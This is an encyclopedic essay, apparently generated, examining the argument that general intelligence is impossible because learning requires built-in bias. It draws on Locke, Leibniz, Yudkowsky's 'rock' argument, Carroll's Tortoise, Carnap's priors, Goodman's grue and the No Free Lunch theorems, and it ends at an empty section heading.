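# Generality and built-in bias: the blank-slate objection to general intelligence

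## What the objection says and the terms it depends on

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many subjects, as when the same person learns a language and repairs a bicycle. Psychologists apply the term to people, and computer scientists apply it to machines. The blank-slate objection is an argument that neither people nor machines could have this ability. Its name comes from the old idea that the mind is a blank slate at birth, starting with no knowledge, preferences or expectations and getting all its content from experience.

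The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A general intelligence would have no preconceptions, since any preconception suits a mind to some problems and unfits it for others.
2. A mind with no preconceptions could neither learn nor act.
3. So there can be no general intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Anyone who wants to defend the idea of general intelligence has to reject one of the premises or show that "preconception" means something different in each.

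Premise 2 has few opponents. In *Innateness in Mind*, a case for nativism, the philosopher Peter Carruthers reports that even empiricists, who trace knowledge to experience, are happy to call basic learning mechanisms innate, because "one cannot, from nothing, learn how to learn". (By "innate" he means "unlearned".) Nativists think that much of the mind is innate, and they disagree with empiricists about how many innate learning mechanisms there are and how specialised they are. The premise is also related to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which no learning method beats any other across all possible problems.

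That leaves premise 1, which is appealing because a mind prepared for one sort of world will do badly in another, so the most general mind ought to be the least prepared. This reasoning has at least two gaps. A preconception might be broad enough to help almost everywhere, such as the expectation that past regularities will continue. A preconception also need not be permanent. Carruthers calls it a fallacy to equate "innate" with "unalterable". Bitter tastes are innately unpleasant, for example, but people can come to enjoy them. Other innate tendencies may last for life and still be overridden with effort; he suggests that everyday intuitions about how objects move, which clash with Newton's physics, are perhaps like this. A false starting assumption will slow a learner down, but it confines the learner only if no amount of evidence or effort can shift it.

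### Three ways of being blank

The word "blank" runs together three kinds of emptiness.

A mind might have no process that turns inputs into conclusions. White paper takes whatever is written on it but, like a rock, infers nothing.

A mind might be able to process information but have no preference among generalisations. Given the numbers 2, 4, 6, such a learner would rate 8 and 107 as equally good guesses for the next number, since some rule fits the first three numbers and gives 8, and another fits them and gives 107. It could store and recite the numbers it had seen, but it would have no grounds for expecting any particular number to come next.

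Or a mind might have no goals, like a satellite navigation unit with a perfect map but no destination, which can work out any route but doesn't recommend one.

A system can have some of these without the others. A filing system stores and retrieves without generalising, and a weather model generalises well without wanting anything. Premise 2 therefore makes three claims, each for a different reason, and premise 1 is more plausible for some than for others. Nobody supposes that a general mind must lack any process for thinking. It is also not obvious why a goal should narrow a mind's abilities, since someone who wants to be rich may study law or geology to get there. Premise 1 is most plausible when applied to preferences among generalisations, because a learner that favours some patterns is at a disadvantage wherever those patterns fail to hold.

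A finer inventory comes from the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*. He writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things in the mind, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. For Marcus, a true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at some tiny value, such as a single operation that adjusts the strength of connections in response to reward, and everything else would come from experience. He adds that *a* cannot literally be zero, citing the No Free Lunch theorem.

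The equation only lists the quantities separately, but that helps prevent a common mistake, which is to conclude that a learner needs much innate knowledge because it needs something innate. A mind could have a rich *a* and an empty *k*, with a great deal of machinery for learning and no innate facts about anything. Marcus also allows each of the three innate quantities to be specific to a subject or general across subjects, so even a large innate endowment need not be specific to any subject.

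### Locke, Leibniz and Pinker

The philosopher John Locke usually gets the credit for the idea of the blank slate. The English phrase is a loose translation of the medieval Latin *tabula rasa*, or scraped tablet, according to *From The Blank Slate*, an extract from the psychologist Steven Pinker's book. Locke instead used the image of paper. In *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he supposes the mind to be "white paper, void of all characters", and asks how it comes to be furnished. He answers that its ideas come from experience, through two channels. Sensation brings in ideas such as yellow, cold and bitter. Reflection, the mind's notice of its own operations, brings in ideas such as doubting, reasoning and willing.

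A mind can reflect on its own reasoning only if it already reasons, and Locke traces such operations to powers that belong to the mind itself. He accepted these powers but rejected innate principles, propositions like "Whatsoever is, is" that his opponents thought nature had printed on every soul. In Book I, he objects that children have no notion of such maxims, and that it is close to a contradiction to say that a truth is in the mind if the mind has never perceived it. Some defenders fall back on claiming only that people are born with the capacity to know these truths. Locke replies that nobody ever denied this, and that by this standard every truth anyone learns would count as innate. He assumes throughout that people have natural faculties, and he points out that a creature with eyes does not need inborn ideas of colour.

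In the chapter *No Innate Practical Principles*, Locke also grants that nature gives people a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, which always influence what they do. He classes these as inclinations of the appetite, not truths known to the understanding. So the mind he describes starts without ideas or principles but has both a process and goals. It is less clear whether it also has preferences among generalisations. Locke lists faculties for compounding and abstracting ideas, but he also likens the understanding, when it receives simple ideas, to a mirror that cannot refuse an image. Marcus describes his own minimal blank slate as essentially Locke's view. That seems unfair to Locke, who left the mind far more than one rule for adjusting connections.

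The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote a book-length reply to Locke, the *Nouveaux Essais sur l'entendement humain* (*New Essays*), between 1703 and 1705, but it was not published until 1765. Leibniz frames the dispute as whether the soul starts as a blank tablet or already contains the sources of various notions, which outside objects merely rouse. He calls the *tabula rasa* a fiction that nature does not admit, and complains that its defenders cannot say what remains once they have taken away the ideas. If they answer that bare faculties remain, he replies that there are no bare faculties, and that there is always a disposition "towards one action rather than another" (in the modernised English of Early Modern Texts). This is close to the modern point that a learner must favour some generalisations before the evidence forces it to.

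Leibniz then takes up an old scholastic maxim, that nothing is in the intellect which was not first in the senses, and adds an exception: the intellect itself. Locke could have accepted that wording, but Leibniz included in the intellect notions such as substance, sameness and cause, which he thought the senses could never provide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* (2008) recounts that he preferred to compare the mind to veined marble, in which the pattern of the veins suits a statue of Hercules better than any other figure. He argued that experience only presents particular cases, whereas people know that some truths, such as those of geometry, hold in every possible case, so something other than experience must contribute to that knowledge. Leibniz also suggested that part of what is innate might be ways of reasoning rather than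 stored ideas, which an empiricist has little reason to dispute. David Hume, a stricter empiricist than Locke, remarked (perhaps jokingly) that all our impressions are innate, in the sense that they are original to the mind.

The term "blank slate" is widely used today in large part because of Pinker's 2002 book of that title. In a later article, also titled *The Blank Slate*, Pinker (2006) acknowledges that Locke never used the metaphor. Pinker was arguing largely against modern social thought. According to Carruthers, Pinker thinks the doctrine remains appealing because it fits a hope of unlimited human progress, since the right upbringing could make anything of people who are born blank.

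It is less clear whether many scientists believed in the blank slate. *Meet the Flintstones*, a hostile review in The New Republic, describes the nurture side of the debate as Pinker's "demon". Peter (2005), a friendlier reader writing in *Blank Slate* on the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks Pinker makes a good case for a widespread bias towards the blank slate but goes wrong in looking for clear-cut scientific enemies. Pinker names connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple neuron-like units, as a scientific defence of the doctrine. But Peter notes that the two connectionist books Pinker cites take care to explain that their models leave room for genetic influences on behaviour.

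The same is true of more recent empiricists. Carruthers thinks that they probably do not, and should not, deny that people are born with separate senses, several distinct memory systems and partly distinct networks for emotion and motivation. They may be less willing to accept his further conclusion that anyone who accepts separate senses has accepted some specialised learning mechanisms, since vision is an unlearned system for learning about colours, shapes and positions, and hearing is another for learning about sounds. The machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun comes closest to extreme empiricism in this literature. Marcus recalls that in a 2017 debate he proposed ten elements that artificial intelligence might need to have innately, and LeCun rejected all ten. But even a system built according to LeCun's views starts with a learning algorithm.

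### Two senses of "bias"

Much of the objection's force comes from the word "bias", which often stands in for "preconception" and has two quite separate technical meanings.

Suppose a commuter's bus has come at about ten past eight on twenty of the last twenty-two working days. She expects it at about ten past eight tomorrow. Her records fit equally well with the theory that the bus keeps this timetable until today and comes at noon from tomorrow, but she doesn't consider that theory. Her preference for the steady timetable is an inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data equally well. When statisticians express such a preference as probabilities assigned to the rival hypotheses before any data come in, they call it a prior.

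Now suppose that on the two remaining days the bus was late and she stood in the rain. When asked how often it is late, she says "half the time", though the true figure, according to her own records, is one day in eleven. If she and others regularly let vivid memories inflate their estimates in this way, her answer shows a cognitive bias, a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated norm of accuracy or logic.

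She could not plan her morning without the inductive bias. She could do very well without the cognitive one.

The argument needs a single meaning of "preconception" on which both premises are true, but each of these two meanings leaves one premise unsupported or doubtful. If the word means cognitive bias, premise 1 is quite attractive, since a good general reasoner should presumably be free of systematic error. But premise 2 is then unsupported, because nothing so far suggests that a mind has to misremember buses in order to learn. If it means inductive bias, premise 2 is solid but premise 1 is doubtful, because a mind can lean towards steady timetables and still learn about a great many things. Using a different meaning in each premise makes both plausible, but the conclusion then doesn't follow from them.

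People make a more ambitious version of the same error when they move from "every learner needs a bias" to "an intelligent machine would need our biases", and sometimes to the claim that it would need our feelings too. Minds that generalise well under human conditions may also tend to err in human ways, but that is a psychological claim and needs psychological evidence. It does not follow from the fact that the sequence 2, 4, 6 has more than one continuation.

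### What "general" means

The other word that needs care is "general", which applies both to the parts of a mind and to the whole.

A domain-general mechanism works on many kinds of problem, while a domain-specific one works on a single kind, such as faces, food or language. The traditional candidate for a domain-general mechanism is association, the strengthening of a link between things that occur together, since the same process could link a bell to food or a name to a face. Carruthers's example of a domain-specific mechanism is the one a Saharan desert ant uses to find its way home. The ant wanders out in search of food, keeping a running tally of its direction (from the sun) and its distance (from a rough count of its steps), and then heads straight back to a nest it cannot see. This is learning, because the ant takes in new information on every trip, but the mechanism handles only positions.

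A general mind need not consist of domain-general parts. It might cover a wide range of problems by having many specialised mechanisms, which is roughly how the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby picture the human mind. A domain-general mechanism also does not guarantee a general mind, because a learner that could master anything will know only chess if it encounters only chess positions.

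A mind has general intelligence, in the ordinary sense, if it is competent at a wide range of problems. It has universal intelligence if it is competent at every computable problem, meaning every problem that some computer program could in principle solve. Humans have general intelligence but fall far short of universal intelligence. For example, a short program can print a million digits that follow a strict rule but look random to every reader, however long they study them.

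Premise 1 is most plausible when "general" means "universal". A mind that has to cope with every computable problem cannot assume anything that rules one out, though it might still treat some as likelier than others. The premise is much less plausible for general intelligence in the ordinary sense. The problems people actually face vary widely but have a lot in common: objects mostly stay where someone put them, and what worked yesterday mostly works today. A mind could take this for granted and still be fully general across those problems. A defender of the objection can reply that such a mind is only a specialist in the familiar world, and that humans are too. But this reply weakens the conclusion, which no longer rules out a machine that can learn whatever people can learn. Most people have that ability in mind when they ask whether general intelligence is possible.

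## The argument that a mind without assumptions is a rock

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, defends premise 2, the claim that a mind with no preconceptions could neither learn nor act. In his 2008 essay *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, now on the website Read the Sequences, he claims that removing every assumption from a mind would leave a rock.

Yudkowsky wanted to show that no argument, however good, would persuade every possible mind; he was not writing about whether general intelligence is possible. He had in mind people who hoped that an advanced machine would find the correct morality by itself. Some of them believed in a moral principle that any such machine would have to accept. Others, including Yudkowsky in 1996, hoped that a machine free of human constraints would become virtuous. He came to think that programmers would have to give a machine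 good values deliberately, and that nothing in physics prevents this.

He thinks these people imagine a ghost in the machine. They picture programming a computer as giving orders to a servant, who can read an order, decide that it is foolish and refuse it. If a machine had such a servant inside it, with a core of reasonableness that no programmer had put there, a good enough argument could appeal to that core and bypass the program. But a computer has nothing apart from its program that could review the code. Only more code can do that, and if nobody wrote it, no review takes place. He thinks the same is true of brains, with neurons in place of code.

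Some philosophers object that a reasoner's prior, its starting probabilities, is arbitrary. Nobody can force every possible mind to start with the same prior, so these philosophers say that such reasoning rests on unjustified assumptions. Yudkowsky replies that they are imagining the ghost again, this time as a neutral judge, an "ideal philosophy student of perfect emptiness", who accepts only what someone can prove to him from nothing. Yudkowsky says a mind without assumptions would be a rock, because removing them all also removes whatever would have weighed the proof.

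Yudkowsky gives two arguments for the wider thesis that no argument persuades every mind. The first is that about two to the power of a trillion minds can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This is only a reason for suspicion, since some claims do hold for all of them, such as the claim that each can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. His second argument is better because it shows how to construct a mind that rejects any given argument. If a mind accepts the argument when one of its transistors outputs +3 volts, a near-copy could have a trapdoor under that transistor and a little grey man who climbs out at the crucial moment and sets the output to −3 volts. The copy would reject the argument without breaking any law of physics.

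This argument moves rather quickly from assumptions to machinery. People who see a black swan give up the assumption that all swans are white, and their minds keep working. Perhaps every assumption is a belief like this one, which a mind could drop and still work. Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that some of what a mind starts with could not be one of its beliefs, and he takes it from a Victorian dialogue.

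### Achilles and the Tortoise

Lewis Carroll, a mathematician as well as a children's author, published *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in the journal *Mind* in 1895. According to Abeles and Moktefi's introduction to *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (2017), the piece received no replies in his lifetime, although logicians had responded at once to a puzzle he published the year before. Philosophers of logic now treat it as a classic.

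The Tortoise takes three statements from the first proposition of Euclid's geometry:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

Achilles agrees that anyone who accepts A and B must accept Z. The Tortoise then asks to be treated as someone who accepts A and B but not the connection between them and Z, and challenges Achilles to force him, by logic, to accept Z. So Achilles asks him to grant the connection as well:

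- C: If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants it as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook, but he still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another "if", and that someone might fail to see its truth. They add it:

- D: If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise accepts D but still refuses to accept Z. Achilles says that logic would now force him to accept it. The Tortoise replies that anything logic requires is worth writing down, so Achilles adds it to the notebook as E. Some months later they are still adding steps, with about a thousand written down and several million to come.

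The Tortoise, as he presents himself, lacks modus ponens, the step that takes a reasoner from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Achilles offers him only statements, and he already has enough of those. A reasoner without modus ponens gains nothing from the further premise "if P, and if P then Q, then Q", because using that premise also requires modus ponens. Achilles goes wrong as soon as he offers C, because by asking for another premise he concedes that Z did not already follow from A and B, when in fact it did.

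The philosopher Peter Winch concluded that inferring is an activity, and that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*). Carroll's Tortoise can do it. When he says that he need not grant Z until he has granted E, he is drawing an inference, and a creature that lacked modus ponens could not have made that argument.

### Beliefs and the process that uses them

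In *Created Already in Motion*, Yudkowsky uses the dialogue to separate a mind's beliefs, which he pictures as a pool of stored sentences, from the process that acts on them, which he calls a dynamic. Modus ponens is a dynamic that adds Y to the pool when the pool contains X and "if X then Y". A rock has no such dynamic, so if someone carved A, B, C and D on its side, Z would never appear underneath. Carving the rule itself would only add another sentence, so a mind has to start with a dynamic already running.

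Yudkowsky argues that beliefs about goals do not give a mind goals, just as beliefs about logic do not give it the ability to infer. Suppose a mind believes that a toddler is on the train tracks and that, if so, pulling the toddler off is "fuzzle", an invented word. It can conclude that pulling the toddler off is fuzzle and still do nothing, unless it also has a dynamic that sends whatever it labels fuzzle to the system that controls its movements. Adding the belief that acting on fuzzle things is fuzzle would not make it act. Even a proof that minds which act on fuzzle things are more fuzzle than minds which do not would change its behaviour only if it already tended to rewrite itself in response to such proofs.

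However, much of what counts as process can instead be stored, as beliefs are. A computer keeps most of its programs in memory as data and can load or delete them, provided that its processor carries out the instructions stored there. Logicians can likewise write nearly all of elementary logic as axioms, leaving modus ponens as the only rule of inference. A mind might therefore learn or revise almost everything in it, as long as something in it acts on what it has stored. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that some process be innate, not any knowledge.

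The rock argument can support premise 2 of the blank-slate objection, but it then weakens premise 1, that the mind with the fewest preconceptions is the most general. If removing every preconception leaves a rock, there is no ideal mind without preconceptions, and it is hard to see why a mind should count as more general the closer it is to a rock.

### Whether logic binds every mind

Several readers thought Yudkowsky was attacking a view that nobody holds. In the comments on *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, one reader said everyone knows irrational minds are possible, and the serious claim is that some arguments would convince any sufficiently rational mind. Others objected to Yudkowsky's use of the word "mind". One said he applied it to any computable function, whereas a real mind has to steer an agent through the world, and the world restricts what will work. Another imagined a copy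 of himself fitted with a device that reset him whenever he heard a certain question. He would call the copy a mind and the device something outside it, and the same objection applies to the little grey man.

Five years later, the blogger Chris Hallquist found that some people accepted Yudkowsky's claim about moral arguments but assumed that mathematics and science were exempt. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013), he replied that the claim applies to all arguments, since there are possible minds that do not recognise modus ponens and others that expect the opposite of whatever they have seen. He did not think this made logic or physics a matter of opinion, because the Earth's age would be the same even if some possible mind believed in a young Earth regardless of the evidence.

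One comment on Hallquist's post noted that a "universally compelling" argument could mean one that could convince even a rock, or one that could convince any sufficiently sane mind. Another commenter suspected that the second meaning was a dodge. If "sufficiently sane" just means "uses modus ponens and so on", then the critics are protecting their favourite arguments by refusing to count as a mind anything that rejects them. A third answered that sanity could mean a tendency to reach true conclusions from a wide variety of evidence. We would then discover that sane minds use modus ponens, rather than stipulate it, because minds that flout it tend to end up with false beliefs. This seems a good answer to the charge of dodging, but it replaces a claim about all minds with a claim about successful ones, and Yudkowsky had no need to deny the claim about successful minds.

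Philosophers have an older form of this dispute. In *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, Conant (1991) traces through Kant, Frege and Wittgenstein the question of whether illogical thought is possible. One answer is that some logical laws are part of what makes something thought, so anything that broke them would not be thought. A review of *The Logical Alien*, a collection of essays on Conant's work, treats this as the central insight of his paper. The German article *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends Frege's position that the basic laws of logic hold independently of us, and that beings who thought in contradiction to them would be in error. This position does not depend on the earlier answer.

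Neither position shows that a student could learn without starting assumptions. If logical laws are part of what thinking is, then something that truly lacked modus ponens would not be thinking at all, and Yudkowsky could class it with the rock. If the laws hold whether or not anyone follows them, then the Tortoise is wrong to refuse Z, but being wrong does not make him accept it. Yudkowsky's claim was only about what it takes for a mind to accept Z.

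A mind has to form expectations about what it has not yet seen, and logic alone does not determine what those expectations should be. For example, the sun has risen every day so far, but there is no contradiction in supposing that it will not rise tomorrow.

### The charge of circularity

People believe that the sun will rise tomorrow because it has risen every day so far. This assumes that the future will be like the past. Defending that assumption by saying that it has always held is circular, because it relies on the past to predict the future. Occam's razor, the preference for simpler theories, has the same problem, since the natural defence of it is that it has worked before. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, Yudkowsky considers an opponent who argues that if scientists may make an assumption they cannot justify, so may everyone else, including people who believe on faith.

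Yudkowsky admits that the rules of probability do not solve the problem. Suppose someone draws nine balls from an urn, three red and six white, and two reasoners work out the chance that the next one is red. The first thinks that the urn's maker picked a number at random between 0 and 1 and made it the chance of red for every ball. By a formula that goes back to Laplace, the answer is then (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. The second is sure that the urn started with ten balls of each colour. Seven of the eleven that remain are red, so the answer is 7/11. Neither has made a mistake in the arithmetic. For the second reasoner, each red ball makes the next one less likely to be red. That is right for an urn of that kind, but it would be disastrous to reason the same way in general and expect the sun to rise less with each sunrise. Minds that reason this way in general could exist, and they could treat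 a method's past failures as a reason to keep using it.

He answers that every assumption is open to question, but that people can question their assumptions only with the minds they have. To decide whether to trust your brain, you ask how well it has done, on what sorts of problem, and how it came to exist. Natural selection shaped it for life on the savanna, so it is likely to be unreliable in some areas, such as mathematics. But natural selection would also have quickly eliminated any brain that expected the opposite of what usually happened. The inquiry goes round in a loop, using each assumption while examining it, and never stops at any one of them.

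This does not justify every belief that supports itself. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it, one saying that everything on the sheet is true and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The first sentence supports the second, but nobody can explain how the ink could have come to match the atom. Natural selection and the senses do explain how a brain's beliefs can come to match the world. A mind that examines itself can also find that it is flawed. People who give up a religion do so without first discarding all their assumptions. While they still believe, they notice that their prayers go unanswered or that the story does not make sense even on its own terms.

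This is a convincing account of how minds correct themselves, but a weaker answer to a determined sceptic. The evidence for natural selection is itself inductive, and the minds that expect the opposite of what they have seen can use their own method to approve of it. In *My Kind of Reflection*, Yudkowsky concedes that consistency does not guarantee truth, since someone who invents a map of a city and makes four copies has five maps that agree perfectly and are all wrong. He also concedes that he has not worked out the exact difference between an acceptable loop and a vicious circle. He would let induction help answer whether induction works, but not why it works, since "because induction works" explains nothing. *Epistemic Circularity and Non-Inferential Justification* (Sosna, 2021) raises the more general difficulty that such circular arguments risk being indiscriminate if it is too easy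 to be justified in believing their premises. This presumably means that they would endorse bad methods along with good ones.

A mind can think without winning this debate. As Yudkowsky points out in *A Priori*, natural selection built brains out of matter that had no beliefs, through a process that involved no persuasion. A brain can therefore work properly even if no argument could have produced it. But an assumption held without argument can still be false, and how well a mind predicts depends on how well its assumptions fit the world it is in. For example, the reasoner who expects 7/11 does very well with one kind of urn and badly with many others.

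### Processes that never learn

The rock fails because nothing happens in it, but a great deal could happen in a mind without the mind learning anything. A device could record the colour of every ball drawn from an urn and then predict the next colour by tossing a coin. It would have a memory and a procedure, but its thousandth guess would be no better than its first. Mathematicians have proved a theorem about this kind of failure. The rock argument doesn't exclude this device, because the device has a dynamic from the start.

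Hallquist borrows a stronger example from Yudkowsky, a reasoner who uses all the evidence and calculates flawlessly, unlike the coin-tosser, which ignores its records. This reasoner believes that a monkey filled an urn with ten balls, each with a one-in-four chance of being red regardless of the others. After the first three balls come out red, the reasoner updates its probabilities for every possible mixture of colours and computes the chance that the fourth is red. The answer is still one in four, and no run of red balls will change it, because if the colours are independent, the balls already drawn carry no information about those still inside.

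That reasoner has a definite belief about monkeys, so it is hardly blank. But suppose the chance of red is one in two. Then every sequence of colours is equally likely, and the reasoner favours no pattern over any other. It looks perfectly open-minded, and it is the closest urn equivalent of a learner that rates 8 and 107 as equally good guesses after 2, 4, 6. It has logic, memory, arithmetic and the rules of probability, but after a hundred red balls in a row from a big enough urn, it still gives even odds that the next is red.

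## Proofs that learning needs a bias

The obvious advice for a reasoner who learns nothing from a hundred red balls is to assume that the future will probably resemble the past. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that nobody can justify this assumption, since logic does not guarantee it and an appeal to experience is circular. Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, illustrates the inference with bread. Loaves of a certain appearance have nourished people so far, so people expect the next such loaf to do the same. Henderson says Hume accepted that people draw such inferences and asked what they are based on.

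The twentieth-century philosopher Nelson Goodman added that even someone who expects the future to resemble the past has to say in what respect. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone has examined it before midnight tonight, or if it is blue and no one has. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If emeralds go on being green, the first new one examined tomorrow will be green, but if they go on being grue, it will be blue. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but only because it is written in terms of "green" and "blue". People who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before midnight, green otherwise) would need to mention a time to define "green".

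### Two neutral starting points

A mind might try to avoid bias by treating every possibility alike, but the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who tried to construct a logic of induction, found more than one way to do this. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap 1955) uses the example of four balls from an urn, but three objects are enough to show this.

Each of the three objects is black or white, so there are eight possible arrangements, which SIUE's *A quick intro to the main interpretations of probability*, a university teaching page, lists. The number of black objects can be zero, one, two or three. One reasoner gives equal weight to the eight arrangements. Another gives each of the four numbers a weight of one quarter, then divides that weight equally among the arrangements with that number of black objects.

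| Arrangement | Equal weight on arrangements | Equal weight on numbers |
|---|---|---|
| All three black | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Two black, one white (three arrangements) | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| One black, two white (three arrangements) | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| All three white | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Suppose the first two objects are black. Only two arrangements remain, one with a black third object and one with a white third object. The reasoner who weighted arrangements equally gave each of these 1/8, so the chance that the third is black is 1/2, the same as before anyone looked. The reasoner who weighted numbers equally gave the first 1/4 and the second 1/12, so the chance that the third is black is now (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

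Both starting points look neutral, but only the second allows a reasoner to learn. In the table, it gives an arrangement of matching objects three times the weight of a mixed one, so a reasoner who starts from it expects objects to resemble one another before seeing any. This reasoner's answer is the one Laplace's formula gives, (2 + 1)/(2 + 2). The other reasoner has no such expectation, so it learns nothing about the third object from the first two.

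Carnap thought the choice was easy. He argued that a reasonable method must treat an event as more probable the more often similar events have happened in similar circumstances, and that giving arrangements equal weight violates this rule. He noted that Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein had nevertheless proposed equal weighting, as had John Maynard Keynes in one chapter of a book in which he elsewhere insists on learning from experience. But Carnap later found infinitely many consistent methods that obey his rule, so the rule does not single out one method.

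He also found that both methods depend on how the reasoner divides up the properties. Suppose that four balls are each blue or white. If every arrangement gets equal weight, the chance that all four are white is 1/16. If the reasoner counts dark blue and light blue as separate colours, the chance falls to 1/81, although nothing about the balls has changed. If equal weight goes instead to the possible numbers of balls of each colour, splitting blue in this way lowers the chance from 1/5 to 1/15. Carnap proposed fixing a single division, based on all the properties that the reasoner can distinguish or wants to. This removes the contradiction, but the reasoner still has to get the division from somewhere.

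Goodman's trick makes the difficulty worse. Call either of the first two objects "blite" if it is black, and call the third "blite" if it is white. Both objects seen so far are black, so both are blite. A reasoner who gives equal weight to each possible number of blite objects will put the chance that the third is blite, and therefore white, at 3/4. The same procedure now favours the opposite colour on the same evidence. Giving equal weight to each arrangement yields 1/2 under either description, but a reasoner who does this never learns from the objects seen. This is also the only weighting that stays the same however one swaps the labels at each position, because some swap turns any arrangement into any other, so all eight must have equal weight.

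### Counting the functions that fit

The same thing happens with any finite numbers of objects and colours. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, prove this by counting. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and the learner is trying to find a function, a rule that assigns one output to each input. It has seen the right outputs for m of the inputs.

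A function that fits these observations has its outputs fixed at the m inputs already seen, but can take any of k values at each of the other n − m, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit. At any unseen input, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give each possible output. A learner that considers all the functions that fit equally probable will therefore give each output a probability of 1/k, however many other inputs it has seen.

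In their example, the inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 goes to 8 and 11 goes to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these three observations, or about 288 quintillion, and about 15 quintillion of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible outputs. Most people would guess that 0 goes to 0, on the theory that every number goes to itself.

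One of the rivals is this function, with arithmetic that wraps round like a clock with 19 hours:

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

At 4, 8 and 11 one of the brackets is zero, so the function returns the number itself, as it should. At 0 the brackets multiply to −352, which is 9 on the 19-hour clock.

Learning theory recommends choosing from a small family of functions, because a large one is likely to contain something that fits the data by accident, which is called overfitting. This advice doesn't favor the plain rule over its rival, because both belong to equally small families. There are 361 straight-line functions on this clock, against 130,321 if squares and cubes are allowed as well, but there are also 361 functions that add a straight-line part to x³ − 4x². In either family, any two observations identify a single function. A learner that had started with the cubic family would therefore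 have settled on the rival after seeing 4 and 8, and would then have predicted 11 correctly.

The cubic family looks rigged, and Ebtekar and colleagues admit that they built it from the observations. But they ask why it would look more rigged than the straight lines to a reader who did not know its origin. If the true function is the plain one, the straight-line learner does well and the cubic learner does badly. If the true function is the rival, the reverse is true. Preferring low powers of x is not always safe either. It works very badly for the function that gives 0 for every input below 10 and 10 for all others, which most people would call simple.

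Trial and error does not help either. Suppose a learner picks at random from the functions that fit the data, tests its pick on two further inputs, and repeats this until a pick passes. Only about one pick in 361 will pass, but the passing function's values at the remaining inputs are still random, so it has a 1 in 19 chance of being right at the next one. Scientists who test one guess after another do better than this because their guesses are not random but biased towards the hypotheses that occur to them.

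The computer scientist Tom Mitchell had brought a version of this argument into machine learning decades earlier, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (Mitchell 1980). He considered programs that learn to tell the members of a category from everything else. For example, a program learning which mushrooms are edible might start by allowing every possible division of mushrooms into edible and inedible. Each example rules out the divisions that disagree with it. But for any mushroom the program has not yet seen, exactly half of the remaining divisions class it as edible, so without a bias the program can only memorise its examples.

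### What No Free Lunch theorems average over

The best-known result of this kind is the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) state it as follows in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*: averaged over all problems of sorting things into two classes, every learner is 50 per cent accurate on unseen examples.

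The three objects are enough to check this. Suppose one learner guesses that the third object will match the second, and another guesses that it will differ. Each is right in four of the eight arrangements. The same is true of a learner that always guesses black, or one that follows any other rule, because each combination of colors for the first two objects occurs once with a black third object and once with a white one.

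The theorem counts only unseen examples, so memorised ones don't count, and it gives every possible problem the same weight. Both assumptions limit what follows from it. Under Carnap's other weighting, which gives each possible number of black objects the same weight, the learner that expects a match is right two thirds of the time and the learner that expects a difference is right one third of the time. The theorem therefore allows one learner to beat another on every problem that anyone will ever meet, provided that it loses on enough of the others.

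Other versions do not average over the possible problems or weight them in any way. Belot (2020) calls these theorems "absolute" in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*. One example is a textbook result by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, which shows that for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly, although another learner succeeds.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had earlier shown how to make such a task for any machine that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. Each digit in the sequence is the opposite of what the machine predicts after seeing the digits before it, so the machine is wrong every time. Yet the sequence is perfectly regular, because a computer could produce it by running a copy of the machine and reversing each prediction. Putnam added that one can always build a second machine that predicts everything the first can and this sequence as well. But the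 same method produces a sequence that the second machine always gets wrong, so there is no best learning machine.

Belot proves that failure is also far more common than success. A method succeeds on an endless sequence if, after some point, it predicts every digit correctly. The digits before that point then determine the rest of the sequence, because each later digit is the one the method predicts. So each finite opening leads to at most one success. The finite openings can be numbered in an endless list, so the successes can be too, but the sequences on which the method fails are too numerous for any such list.

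These results rule out universal intelligence in the strict sense, since for every machine there is a computable sequence that it cannot predict. They don't support the idea that a mind would become more general by shedding its preconceptions. Putnam's construction does not defeat a blank mind that tosses a coin for each digit, but such a mind is right only about half the time on every sequence. The sequence that defeats a particular machine may never come up unless an opponent has a copy of the machine and wants it to fail.

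### Learning to learn, and evolution

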